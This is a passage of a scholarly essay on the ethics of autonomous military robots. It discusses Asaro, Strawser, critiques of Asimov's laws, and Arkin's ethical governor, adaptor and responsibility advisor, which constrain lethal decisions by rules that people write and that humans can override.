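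In his paper, Asaro even imagines robots taking over a country in a kind of revolution, and asks whether another state would have a just cause to intervene. Ordinary faults are a more pressing matter. In the interview he discusses supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, who said the response to a nuclear attack should be automatic because humans would react too slowly. He thinks this intuition misleads people because they consider only the attack the system is built for. They should compare the chance of such an attack with the chance of a malfunction.

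Let *p* be the yearly chance of an attack that only an automatic system could stop, and *L* the loss it would prevent. Let *q* be the yearly chance that the system fires when there is no attack, and *M* the loss this would cause. Automation is worth having only if *pL* is greater than *qM*. If both losses are a nuclear war, *L* and *M* are equal and only the probabilities matter. With invented figures, if the chance of such an attack is one in 10,000 and the chance of a false launch is one in 1,000, the system adds about ten times as much risk of catastrophe as it removes. Asaro grants that the stakes are much smaller with battlefield robots but thinks the same reasoning applies.

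In 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries in automatic mode mistook a British Tornado and an American F-18 for enemy missiles and shot both down. These were tragedies within an alliance. If one of the aircraft had belonged to a nervous neighbouring state, its government would have had to decide within hours whether to believe the American explanation that the system had malfunctioned.

### Strawser's duty to protect soldiers

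The philosopher Bradley Strawser, who later taught at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues in *Moral Predators* (2010) that armed forces often have a duty to use uninhabited aircraft to protect their own personnel. He starts from what he calls the principle of unnecessary risk. Under this principle, someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal should not expose that person to lethal risk unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The principle also requires, other things being equal, that the chosen means not violate the demands of justice or make the world worse.

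If a robot can defuse a roadside bomb as well as a technician can, an officer who sends the technician anyway risks a life needlessly. Strawser argues that it is likewise wrong to put a pilot over a target if a remotely operated aircraft can carry out the justified mission without a significant loss of capability. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes his view that drones continue a long history of "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe".

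This duty holds only with "other things being equal", a phrase of Strawser's that *The Moral Case for Drones* (2012), a sympathetic blog post, repeats. The mission must be just, because an unjust attack is as wrong with a drone as with a rifle. If the drone sees less well than a pilot would and so kills more civilians, other things are no longer equal. In a newspaper article that First Things' *Drone Use Is or at Least Can Be Moral* (2012) quotes, Strawser said that drones can be morally preferable if they are more discriminate than less precise weapons that put their operators at greater risk.

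The most important limit concerns weapons that choose their own targets. Strawser considers the objection that drones will lead to such weapons. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that these weapons are impermissible, but denies that drones will lead to them, since armed forces can use remotely operated aircraft without moving on to autonomous ones.

His principle explains why they could stop. It justifies using a machine when that removes risk from a person, and an operator thousands of miles away is already safe. Letting the aircraft pick its own targets would protect that operator from almost nothing. A case for autonomy has to rest on something else, such as speed, jammed radio links or the cost of operators, and none of these is a duty to soldiers. But if the enemy can cut the links, the alternative to an autonomous weapon may be a crewed one, and the principle would favour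 autonomy again unless the demands of justice rule it out. Sparrow and his critics were arguing about whether they do.

A critical blog post, also titled *Moral Predators*, argues that strikes outside judicial oversight fail to meet the "demands of justice", and so fail the condition that Strawser's own principle sets. The objection is serious because, as Asaro said in an interview, lethal robots were then used most often in Pakistan, where there was no declared war and where the CIA, not the military, controlled the missions. Strawser can correctly reply that his duty does not apply to unjust strikes, but the duty then covers fewer of the strikes of 2010 than his paper's subtitle, *The Duty to Employ Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles*, suggests.

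### Whether both can be right

Strawser rejects the threshold objection. He thinks it would count against anything that protects soldiers, and that a clear duty to soldiers now should not give way to a guess about future wars.

Strawser and Asaro are partly discussing different decisions. Strawser takes a mission as given and asks which aircraft should fly it. Asaro says in the interview that an individual mission is the hardest case for a critic of robots, because a robot may well spare more civilians than the cruise missile an army would otherwise fire. He objects that ethical frameworks ignore "how technologies change the options we have". A commander who has a drone should perhaps use it, but a parliament could still refuse to buy drones if it expects them to draw the country into bad wars.

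But Strawser cannot leave the matter entirely to parliaments. His own principle forbids means that make the world worse, and drones do that if they cause more unjust wars. He has to answer that the claim that drones make wars easier to start is too uncertain to outweigh a known risk to a pilot. So the disagreement is largely about evidence.

It also matters which wars become easier to start. The United States lost soldiers in Somalia in 1993 and stayed out of Rwanda during the genocide the next year. People who think it should have intervened will not see every obstacle to war as good. The claim that robots make wars easier to start is an argument against robots only if they would add more unjust wars than just ones. That is plausible if fear of casualties restrains leaders whose reasons for war are weak, but nobody in the early debate showed it.

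Blanchard and Taddeo, whose work the British defence ministry funded, doubt that the threshold claim belongs in just war theory. A leader who has not exhausted the alternatives acts unjustly whatever weapons he has, so the leader, not the weapon, breaches the principle of last resort. They also think nobody can reliably calculate how robots would affect a series of future wars, since the length and severity of each war would affect the next. Their point about last resort is logically sound but offers little reassurance, because Asaro was predicting how leaders would behave, and the principle does not stop wars if leaders ignore it. Blanchard and Taddeo call this an empirical question and allow that new weapons may influence a leader's judgement about whether the last resort has come.

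Roff (2015), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus ad Bellum Proportionality*, considers defence against an attack, the easiest kind of war to justify. She argues that even this war fails the proportionality test if a state knowingly plans to fight it with autonomous weapons, because of their likely effects on ending the war and achieving its just aims. Her argument also relies on a prediction, but about how a war would end rather than whether leaders would be tempted to start one.

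### What evidence the claim needs

To show that robots make wars easier to start, a researcher would have to find that governments with armed robots use force where they would otherwise have held back. Counting drone strikes cannot show this, because some strikes replace raids or bombing that would have happened anyway. Comparing countries with and without drones can also mislead, because countries that are already fighting have the most reason to buy them. The United States, for example, expanded its armed drone fleet after it had gone to war in 2001.

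The early authors had no study of this kind. Their best example was Pakistan. Asaro argued in the interview that drones allowed a lethal American presence there that "would not be possible otherwise". He listed the alternatives as open consent from the Pakistani government, an extension of the Afghan war zone, an act of war against Pakistan, or covert raids by pilots and commandos who would not have had prisoner-of-war rights if captured. This is good evidence that drones made the campaign easier. "Not possible" is too strong, since the United States fired cruise missiles at targets in Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998 and sent commandos into Pakistan to kill Osama bin Laden in 2011. But neither was a years-long campaign, and drones made it possible to strike week after week with little political damage.

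The assumption that casualties restrain leaders also needs support. FPRI's *Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs* (2019) attributes Americans' strong distaste for heavy losses to the Civil War, which killed more than 600,000 soldiers. Yet the United States later fought in both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. The essay makes an exception for wars that the public sees as a matter of national survival, which might cover the world wars but hardly Vietnam.

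Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, offers a theory to support the claim. States could usually avoid a war by agreeing in advance on the settlement it would produce. They fight when they disagree about who would win or how much each side is prepared to suffer, and when both have reasons to bluff. Fighting settles the disagreement because it inflicts real losses. A battle between robots would show whose machines are better but reveal little about how much either country would endure. Gartzke concludes that if fighting caused fewer losses, conflict would be more frequent but less decisive, and combatants who want to inflict real pain would be more tempted to attack civilians. Asaro predicted more wars of the kind that leaders must persuade the public to support, whereas Gartzke's theory suggests more small, undeclared campaigns, which fits Pakistan well. But Gartzke is reasoning from a model,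 and he points out that no war without human combatants has ever happened.

James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tested parts of the mechanism in experiments for *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), a study for the US Army War College. They asked Americans about hypothetical operations and found more support for force when drones replaced ground troops. This supports Asaro's view of the public, but it does not show that leaders act on the difference, and respondents faced no consequences for approving an imaginary strike. In 2016, *Ethics, Technology & War*, an essay from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, still said only that the new weapons "could" breed conflict by making it less politically damaging.

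In Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022), national security professionals played through simulated crises in which the other side shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft, and they escalated less over the drone. Similarly, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. So machines may make it easier both to enter a confrontation and to back out of one. The second effect depends on the machine being the only casualty, so it would not apply if a robot had crossed a border and killed the guards.

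## Why the authors rejected Asimov's laws of robotics

Sparrow, Asaro and Strawser argued about whether armies may use robots at all. An engineer who builds one must also decide what rules it will follow, and in the 2000s many people assumed that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov had already written them. Asimov devised his Three Laws of Robotics in 1940 with the editor John W. Campbell and first published them in the 1942 story "Runaround", as Roger Clarke recounts in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993). Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the others. In a 1985 novel Asimov placed above all three a Zeroth Law that protects humanity as a whole, so a robot may harm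 one person if that saves the species.

In the stories, manufacturers build the laws into each robot's brain, and the robot cannot choose to disobey. Asimov expected real engineers to do much the same. According to the University of Memphis' *The 3 Laws of Robotics*, he thought the laws only spelled out the safety measures people build into any tool.

Journalists often measured military robots against these laws. The blog post *Ethics of Killer Robots* (2007) shows that after reports in January 2007 of South Korean guard robots that could fire on people, Philip Argy, president of the Australian Computer Society, began a newspaper article on them with the First Law. *The ethics of robot warriors* (2008), a report on Arkin's work in the trade magazine GCN, also opened with Asimov and then asked what his laws could mean for a robot in combat.

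Arkin thought Asimov's laws were irrelevant to military robot ethics. In his 2007 report, as quoted in lemonodor's *Ethics in Lethal Robots* (2008), he praised the laws' simplicity but called them "at best a strawman" for starting the debate. He cited the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, who had also rejected them as a basis for machine ethics. Lin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after several pages of discussion.

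### A weapon cannot obey the First Law

Asimov's First Law forbids robots from harming people, but armies arm robots in order to harm people. In *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, Singer (2009) gives the example of drones armed with Hellfire missiles. Lin and colleagues concluded that the laws would therefore not apply to war even if all their other faults were fixed.

A robot that obeyed the First Law would have to refuse to fire and also shield enemy soldiers from its own side, because the law forbids it to let people come to harm. Clarke notes that the law gives a robot no way to tell a good person from a bad one, and that the robot might have to restrain someone defending himself against an attacker.

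One way to repair the First Law would be to define "human" so that it excludes the enemy. Singer mentions a story in which robots recognise only one group of people as human and commit genocide without breaking any of Asimov's laws. A more decent repair would be to forbid harm to anyone except the people whom the laws of war allow an army to attack. But that rule would only restate the duty of discrimination, which is already part of the laws of war that Arkin started from.

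Singer also objects to the Second Law, because an army does not want a robot that obeys every human, including Osama bin Laden. Clarke similarly notes that if a robot guard must obey any human, an intruder could disable it by telling it to wait.

Singer's objection to the Third Law is weaker. He argues that a survival instinct would defeat the purpose of sending machines on dangerous missions. But the Third Law ranks below the Second, so a robot ordered into a minefield would have to go. Asimov also ranked a robot's survival below human life. Arkin counted it as an advantage that robots need not put their own survival first, since a robot unsure of its target can hold its fire and take the risk.

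### Where the laws fail even in peacetime

Lin and colleagues show that a robot can obey Asimov's laws and still do terrible things, even if it is only a servant and nobody wants it to hurt anyone.

In the simplest case, a robot harms someone without knowing it. Someone asks for water, and the robot brings a glass full of dangerous bacteria. It has not broken the First Law as it understands it, because it did not know the water was harmful. Asimov saw this problem, and a character in a 1957 novel complains that the law ought to say that a robot may do nothing that "to its knowledge" will harm a human.

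The new wording is more honest, but criminals can exploit it. A criminal could divide a murder among several robots, so that one places the dynamite, another attaches the cord and a third lights it, and none knows enough to refuse. In Asimov's own version, which Clarke retells, one robot adds a chemical to a glass of milk and another serves it. Ordinary military practice could produce the same result without any criminal. If one machine detects a target, a second relays its position and a third fires, they may kill a civilian even though each followed its rules on the information it had.

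The First Law's clause about inaction causes trouble whether the designer keeps it or removes it. A robot that had to prevent all harm would keep people away from X-ray machines because of a slight risk of cancer, and it would never do its job. In his editorial *Robot Ethics* (2007), the science-fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer recalls a fictional society in which robots forbid people to do almost anything in case they hurt themselves.

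Without the First Law's clause about inaction, a robot only has to avoid causing harm. Lin and colleagues imagine one that starts an automatic firing sequence, then sees a noncombatant wander into the line of fire. It could stop the gun, but no rule requires it to. This example is not quite convincing, because most people would say that a robot that keeps shooting is harming the civilian, not just failing to help. Clarke's summary of a 1947 Asimov story gives a better example. A robot with the shortened law could drop a heavy weight towards someone, knowing that it was quick enough to catch it. Once the weight was falling, the law would allow the robot not to catch it.

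In another case from Lin and colleagues, a medic holding a knife leans over a wounded fighter. A robot that obeys the First Law has to decide whether it is seeing an operation or a murder. If it guesses wrong, it either attacks the medic or lets an execution go ahead. The wording of the law cannot settle this, so the robot also needs knowledge of medicine, battlefields and what people usually intend.

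The laws can also conflict with themselves or each other. In "Runaround", a robot called Speedy has a weakly worded order to go somewhere dangerous and a strong drive to protect itself, so it circles the danger at the distance where the two balance. As Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines* explains, the humans free Speedy by putting their own lives at risk, which triggers the First Law. But if two people are in equal danger and the robot can save only one, no higher law settles which one to save. The Zeroth Law adds to the problem, because a robot would have to judge when humanity is in enough danger to justify killing someone.

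### What a robot would need to see and understand

To obey the First Law, a robot has to recognise a human being, foresee how its actions will affect that person and decide whether the result is harm. No robot of the period could do this reliably. Singer quotes Rodney Brooks of iRobot, who told people that he could not build the laws into his machines when they asked. Singer also quotes the roboticist Daniel Wilson, who complained that the laws "are in English" and asked how anyone was supposed to program that.

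Lee McCauley of the University of Memphis emailed a handful of researchers to ask whether engineers could implement the laws, and discussed the question in *AI Armageddon and the Three Laws of Robotics* (2007). The University of Memphis page has replies from five people whom he had met or whose papers he knew, so they are not a survey of the field. Doug Blank of Bryn Mawr College wrote that most robots could not see a person as a person, and that this was the easiest part. He added that robots would also need concepts such as harm, intention and self, and would have to work out what would happen if they acted differently. James Kuffner of Carnegie Mellon asked how a programmer could encode "come to harm".

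David Bourne, also of Carnegie Mellon, thought nobody could be certain whether an instruction would drive a robot into a person. A robot arm can look before it moves, but it may fail to see the person, and looking is itself an action that can have consequences. Bourne concluded that it should look anyway. Maja Matarić of the University of Southern California reported that robotics textbooks did not mention the laws, although everyone in the field shared their aim of keeping people safe.

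Wilson's objection is much weaker now that programs can follow instructions in English and describe what is happening in a photograph. The medic with the knife is still a hard case, because even a program that interprets "harm" correctly can misjudge whether it is about to happen, especially when an enemy is trying to mislead it.

### Clarke's extended laws

Clarke, an Australian information-technology consultant, had tried to repair the laws long before the debate on military robots. He published his analysis in two parts, in December 1993 and January 1994. He argued that Asimov's robots behave as if they follow more laws than Asimov wrote down, and he made the missing ones explicit. In his extended set each law gives way to those above it:

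- Meta-Law: a robot may act only if the Laws of Robotics govern its actions.
- Law Zero: it may not injure humanity or, by doing nothing, let humanity come to harm.
- Law One: the same, for an individual human being.
- Law Two: it must obey humans, and also any robot that ranks above it.
- Law Three: it must protect the robot that ranks above it, and also itself.
- Law Four: it must do the job for which it has been programmed.

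A separate Procreation Law forbids a robot to help design or make another robot unless the laws govern that one too.

Clarke's additions are sensible because they allow for a chain of command, which any army would need, while Asimov's laws assume a single robot and its owner. But Law Four ranks below Law One, so a robot whose job is to guard a border with a machine gun still could not shoot anyone. Clarke's extension does not make the laws usable in war, and he did not claim that it did.

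Clarke admitted that even the longer list of laws would not always produce the right behaviour, and that its greater complexity would worsen the old problems and create new ones. Engineers would have to check that every robot followed the laws, but he thought they could not devise an adequate test for a complex military system that an enemy is trying to disrupt. He expected any attempt to agree on real laws to become a political process and end in "fuzzy generalities" that no programmer could use. He also left open who should have a say in what robots do, who should pay for the harm they cause, and who should handle complaints and enforce the rules.

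### The people whom the laws leave out

Those last questions concern people, but Asimov's laws place duties only on robots. Asimov could ignore this gap because in most of his stories the manufacturer leases its robots instead of selling them, so everyone knows whom to blame. Clarke observed that blame is not so clear in real legal systems.

Singer thought the ethics of the people who build and use robots was the bigger issue. He asked where a young roboticist could find a code of ethics about what to build, and who should be allowed to own the robots. The US Department of Homeland Security was already flying six Predators along the border, and police departments were thinking of buying drones. In his reply to McCauley, Aaron Sloman of the University of Birmingham argued that giving special laws to a robot as intelligent as a person would be a kind of racism, and that the designers of less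 intelligent robots had the same responsibilities as people who design nuclear power plants or giant dams.

In July 2009 Robin Murphy, who worked on rescue robots at Texas A&M University, and David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, published three alternatives to Asimov's laws. Murphy said in CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009) that people were taking Asimov seriously as a framework for human-robot interaction. She had already begun to receive hate mail. Woods complained in Ohio State's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) that the culture's view of robots had always been "anti-people, pro-robot".

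Murphy and Woods addressed their first law to people, who may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and machines meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. They wanted robots to carry recorders like an aircraft's black box, and to stop or return home if they lost their signal. They also suggested that developers imagine what a panel of experts would write about them after an accident. Their examples of carelessness included a university team that drove a self-steering car across the United States in 1995 without all the required permits. The authorities stopped the car in Kansas.

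The second and third laws are worded as rules for robots, but only designers can satisfy them. Under the second law, a robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles. It can ignore a hacker, and if someone gives an order beyond his authority, it can ask him to have a superior confirm it. This removes Singer's worry about bin Laden. Under the third law, a robot needs enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly to a human or another machine. Awkward handovers had contributed to failures in other automated systems.

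The alternative laws proposed in "Beyond Asimov" (2009) do not forbid weapons, so an army could adopt them. The first law requires anyone deploying a robot to meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics, so how far it would limit an army's use of robots depends on those standards. In medicine, regulators and years of testing had established how hard a robot may press a scalpel. In 2009 there was no comparable professional standard for a machine that chooses whom to shoot, and the laws of war did not specify how reliable it had to be. The second law requires a robot to respond to people as appropriate for their roles. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands has changed his role, and a robot must recognize that change to respond appropriately.

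### What a story can prove about a rule

Much of the evidence against Asimov's laws is fiction, but some of it is conclusive. A rule that promises safety in every case fails if there is one possible case in which someone obeys it and harm follows. That case can be fictional, as long as the story is coherent and stays within the rule. The story of the two robots that poison the milk shows that someone can be murdered in a household even if all its robots obey the First Law perfectly.

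Asimov's stories cannot show how often his laws would fail in real robots. He wanted the laws to cause trouble, and Clarke quotes his relief that he could always find "a new angle" in their 61 words. McCauley came away from the stories with the opposite impression, that the laws were nearly perfect and failed only in the most improbable situations. That impression is equally unreliable. The laws work so well in the stories because Asimov gave his robots a reliable ability to recognise people and danger, which real engineers could not build.

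Clarke went too far when he concluded that the stories "disprove" the idea that any set of rules could reliably control robots. The stories cover only Asimov's laws and a few variations, and a different set might do better. Lin and colleagues were more careful, calling it plausible that no finite set of rules can guarantee ethical behaviour in all cases.

Even if that claim is true, it is an objection only to those who want a guarantee. Arkin wanted a robot that would behave better than human soldiers, without expecting it to be perfectly ethical, and Lin and colleagues adopted the same standard. A single hypothetical failure does not show that a robot falls short of this standard, because soldiers fail too. A critic would have to show that the robot breaks the laws of war at least as often as soldiers do in similar conditions, which would require trials of the robot and records of what soldiers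 actually do.

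## Arkin's design for a robot that obeys the laws of war

Ronald Arkin set out to build a robot that may kill people, which Asimov's First Law forbids, but only those whom the laws of war allow it to kill. Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, reported that he proposed the project to the Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years. He spent the first year on an opinion survey, the second on a design and the third on a prototype. His 2007 technical report contains the design, and his 2009 book also describes the prototype.

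Arkin claimed that robots could behave better than soldiers, not that they would behave perfectly. He told the New York Times in 2008 that robots "can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can", a statement Routledge quotes on its page for his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He called this a research hypothesis and limited it to the situations in which an army would use such robots. He had in mind narrow tasks alongside troops, such as clearing a building or countering snipers. His wording leaves open which soldiers he meant, and a robot that behaves better than the average infantryman may behave worse than the disciplined unit it replaces.

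The most important of his reasons is that a robot need not protect itself. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, point out that soldiers commonly plead self-defence after killing civilians, an excuse a robot would not have. They concede that there is no guarantee that armies will build robots to protect civilians ahead of themselves. The robot's lack of need for self-protection, like Strawser's duty to protect soldiers, is a reason to send machines but not to make them autonomous.

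Robots also feel no fear, anger or wish for revenge, emotions that Arkin blamed for some of the misconduct reported in the Army's survey of soldiers in Iraq. Robots can combine data from many sensors faster than a person can. They are free of what psychologists call "scenario fulfilment", the habit of reading new information as confirming what one already expects. Arkin thought this habit contributed to the destruction of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes in 1988, which killed 290 people. A robot working beside soldiers could also report their crimes, which might deter soldiers from committing them.

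Some of these advantages have drawbacks. A machine without anger also lacks pity, and soldiers sometimes spare people whom the law lets them kill. Software can also keep a wrong classification, as the Patriot batteries did in 2003.

### Turning the laws of war into tests

Arkin had spent much of his career on robots that connect perception to action through simple behaviours. A behaviour is a function β(s) → r that takes a stimulus s and returns a response r. If the stimulus is a wall, for example, the response may be a turn. Several behaviours run at once, and the controller combines their outputs while a slower program plans the mission as a whole. If one behaviour is to attack tanks, the combined output may be an order to fire, and β includes no test of whether that order is lawful.

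Arkin therefore put another program, the ethical governor, between the controller and the weapons. He took the name from the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, an overview of the research, define the governor's job in symbols, most of which come from the original design:

| Symbol | Meaning |
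|---|---|
| S_i | A situation, numbered i |
| ρ | The response that the controller proposes |
| P | The set of all responses the robot could make |
| ρ_lethal-ij | Lethal response j in situation i, such as firing a particular missile |
| P_l-ethical | The lethal responses that the rules allow |
| P_l-unethical | The lethal responses that the rules do not allow |
| ø | The null response, which is to do nothing |
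| C | The set of all the rules; c_k is a single rule |
| C_Forbidden | The prohibitions, from the laws of war and the rules of engagement |
| C_Obligate | The obligations to attack, from the rules of engagement |
| (p, λ) | A possible target: p is its class, such as combatant, and λ is how certain the robot is of it |
| τ | The least certainty that the mission requires |

The robot may carry out a response ρ only if ρ ∉ P_l-unethical, meaning that ρ is not in the set of unlawful lethal responses. If the controller proposes an unlawful attack, the governor replaces it with no response (ø) or a permitted alternative. It also warns the operator and notifies the planning program, which can look for another way to carry out the mission.

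Nobody can write out every lawful and unlawful shot in advance, so the rules in C supply tests that the governor can apply to new situations. Each rule has a type, a source, a description that people can read and a logical form that a computer can evaluate. The prohibition that protects cultural property has the form "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", which is true when the robot has identified a target near a place such as a temple or a cemetery.

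The governor allows an attack only if:

- every rule in C_Forbidden is false, and
- at least one rule in C_Obligate is true.

Arkin's design allows a robot to attack only if nothing forbids the attack and an obligation requires it. Most codes of conduct would need only the first condition. Arkin added the second partly because it makes responsibility easier to trace. Somebody has to write down in advance what the robot must attack, and that person can be held responsible for it.

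Before the governor applies these rules, the robot's certainty λ about a target must reach the threshold τ. If the threshold is 90 per cent and the robot's estimates are accurate, about one in ten of the targets that only just pass will be mistakes. If its certainty is too low, the robot can move to get a better view. If an enemy it has already identified surrenders or is wounded, the robot calls on friendly troops to take them prisoner.

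The design is cautious in requiring an obligation before the robot can fire, so a robot with no obligations in its memory can never shoot. The prohibitions offer less protection because they depend on evidence. If a hospital is missing from the map and the sensors do not detect it, the rule protecting hospitals will not stop the attack. The robot also cannot choose to show mercy. Once a target passes every test, the robot must fire unless an operator stops it.

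### A convoy next to a hospital

Arkin's group ran the governor on a simulated uncrewed aircraft in MissionLab, the group's own simulator. The aircraft carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs, and could attack only inside "kill zones", areas that the mission plan marked out in advance. In a real robot, Arkin wanted the behaviours themselves to respect the rules, with the governor as a last check. For the demonstration, the group used a controller that proposed to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

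One scenario runs as follows:

1. The aircraft detects a small enemy convoy in a kill zone and identifies it with enough certainty. A hospital stands close by to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north, and a parked taxi to the south.
2. The controller proposes an attack.
3. The governor turns the sensor readings, the map and the mission data into statements, for example that the target is inside the kill zone.
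4. It evaluates the prohibitions and finds that none is true.
5. It evaluates the obligations and finds that one is true, because the mission's rules require the robot to engage enemy convoys.
6. It searches for a weapon and a release point that would keep the harm to civilians acceptable.
7. It finds them and permits the attack.

The governor starts its search with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. The group assigned the GBU-12 bomb a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy, the Hellfire missile 20 per cent and a machine gun 2 per cent. The bomb damages buildings within 500 feet and can kill civilians within 2,000 feet. The governor rejects release points that would damage the hospital or the apartment building, then picks the least harmful of the rest, which may still kill anyone in the taxi.

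Whether that is acceptable depends on a table in which the group rated the military importance of targets from 1 to 5 and specified how much harm to civilians each rating could justify. It rated targets in this area at 2, which allows low harm but not medium or high harm. Only a 5 allows high harm. The group said that all these figures were hypothetical. The computer calculated the geometry, but the people who filled in the table had already decided that a convoy of modest importance could justify killing a few people in a taxi. The laws of war leave that judgement to a commander at the time of the attack, who can look at the particular convoy and taxi.

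The search procedure is also flawed because it tries a less destructive weapon only if the stronger one would do unacceptable harm. Here it never tests the Hellfire, which endangers civilians only within 20 feet and would probably have spared the taxi. Four Hellfires with independent 20 per cent chances would destroy the convoy about 59 per cent of the time. Arkin wanted the robot to follow Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires an attacker to reduce civilian deaths as far as possible and not merely to avoid intending them. A commander who took that seriously would at least have compared the two weapons. Writing the rules down lets outsiders find such flaws, and this one would be easy to fix.

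In another scenario, the aircraft finds enemy fighters gathered at a funeral in a cemetery. The rule on cultural property applies, so the governor blocks the attack and records why. The scenario is based on a September 2006 news report that the American military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral, and the governor's result matches the military's decision. The actual law is more complicated than the coded rule, because a protected place can lose its protection if the enemy fights from it.

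### Restricting weapons after harm

When an attack does more damage than the governor predicted, another component, the ethical adaptor, restricts what the robot may do next. Arkin, in *Moral Emotions for Robots*, describes using a mathematical model of guilt from psychology for this. Guilt here is only a number that rises when a strike is worse than expected. In Barker, in *Robotic Guilt*, a blog post about a New York Times report, the effect is that the robot stops using a weapon once the number passes a threshold. The 2007 design also sets an upper limit:

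If V_guilt > Max_guilt, then P_l-ethical becomes empty.

V_guilt is the current level of guilt and Max_guilt is the limit. When the set of permitted lethal responses is empty, the robot can no longer attack anyone. The adaptor can also change the rules between missions, but operators must see and accept the changes before the robot goes out again.

The adaptor is a sensible safeguard against a weapon that is more destructive than its specifications, because it can only make the robot more restrained during a mission. But it adds to the robot's guilt only when a strike does more harm than the governor predicted. If the governor had predicted the deaths of the people in the taxi, they would add nothing. If the robot bombed a wedding party it had mistaken for fighters, and the bomb did as much damage as predicted, the robot's guilt would not rise until somebody told it who the dead were.

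### The responsibility advisor

Arkin designed the responsibility advisor, the fourth part of the system, to answer Sparrow's argument that nobody could justly take responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does. It takes the operator through five steps before a mission:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of the last training course, and the system checks them.
2. The operator chooses a mission from a list that a commander has approved.
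3. The system displays each obligation to attack in plain language, with news reports of similar cases, and the operator accepts them one at a time.
4. It displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts those too.
5. The operator types his or her name to accept responsibility for the mission.

Arkin and colleagues assign responsibility to the operator, to whoever writes the rules of engagement, and to whoever translates those rules into code.

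Arkin and colleagues say a robot should refuse an unlawful order, but they allow human overrides because Walzer thought a leader facing an "imminent catastrophe" might have to break the laws of war. The final permission to fire is governor ⊕ override, where ⊕ (exclusive or) is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. An override therefore reverses the governor's decision. One operator can stop an attack at once. To force an attack that the governor has refused, two people must authorise it and the operator must acknowledge each rule it would break. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest it might be wiser to leave out the power to force an attack.

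The two-person rule also protects against accidental attacks caused by the override logic. If an operator sent an override to stop an attack just as the governor withdrew its permission, the same signal would become a command to fire. The robot would then fire if a second person's approval were not required.

The responsibility advisor is partly unnecessary as an answer to Sparrow, because Arkin's robot applies rules that people wrote. On Sparrow's landmine model, those people are responsible whether or not they have typed their names to accept responsibility. The advisor makes it easier to prove who they are and what they had read. That could matter a great deal in court, where commanders often claim ignorance.

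Matthias's worry about machines that learn is harder to answer. Arkin and colleagues respond by keeping neural networks out of the ethical parts of the design. Anyone can read the governor's rules, but the rules apply to labels such as "combatant", and the programs that now recognise objects in images are neural networks. An operator can therefore understand every rule and still be unable to predict when the robot will mistake a farmer for a fighter.

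### What the prototype showed

Arkin wrote in his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), that the project had met all its goals. His group had built prototypes of the governor, the adaptor and the responsibility advisor and tested them in simulation, where the programmers supplied the most difficult inputs. The scenario specified the blast radii, the location of the hospital, the importance of each target and whether the people in the cemetery were fighters, so the governor did not have to determine any of these.

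The test of the responsibility advisor was even smaller. One of the experimenters played an inexperienced user and went through two missions. One was the cemetery, and the other came from video footage of an Apache helicopter crew that shot three men planting a bomb and was then ordered to kill the one who was still alive. The advisor displayed the relevant rules on the treatment of prisoners and the wounded. The test showed that the software retrieved the right text, but not whether a tired lieutenant would read it or click past it. Arkin and colleagues said that they were running further experiments to find out whether people who used the advisor followed the law more closely.

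The simulations show that a programmer can express some of the laws of war as conditions, and that a computer can check those conditions before every shot, block any shot that fails them and give the reason. This refutes the view that the laws of war are too vague for any of them to be programmed. The simulations do not support the comparison with soldiers, because no soldiers took part and nobody measured how often the robot would misjudge what was happening on a real street.

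The conclusion of Arkin's 2007 report, reproduced in the Schneier on Security blog post *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, calls the first steps "very preliminary" and lists four "daunting problems": translating treaties into code, keeping behaviour within limits, adapting after violations and making responsibility clear. The list omits telling soldiers from civilians because the project assumed that somebody else would solve that problem. Arkin and colleagues concede in their overview that accurate identification was "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", but they expected that better sensors and shared data would eventually make robots better at it than people. Noel Sharkey was the most persistent critic of that expectation.

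### Canning's rule that machines attack weapons

In *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems* (2006), John Canning proposed avoiding much of the identification problem by having machines attack machines and leaving people to attack people. An autonomous robot could destroy a tank, a missile launcher or a rifle on its own, but a human would have to approve any attack aimed at a person. Before destroying a rifle, the robot might use a non-lethal weapon to persuade the enemy to drop it and move away.

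The idea had advantages for the Navy. One operator could supervise many robots if most of their targets needed no approval, and the Phalanx was already attacking missiles without it. The idea might also ease the legal review that a new American weapon must pass. In Dabringer's volume, Canning and Dabringer list what such a review typically covers: military necessity, the ability to tell lawful targets from protected people and objects, unnecessary suffering, treaties and domestic law. They say that most of the ethical concern about armed robots comes from the problem of telling lawful targets from unlawful ones. A radar or a missile launcher is much easier to recognise than a combatant.

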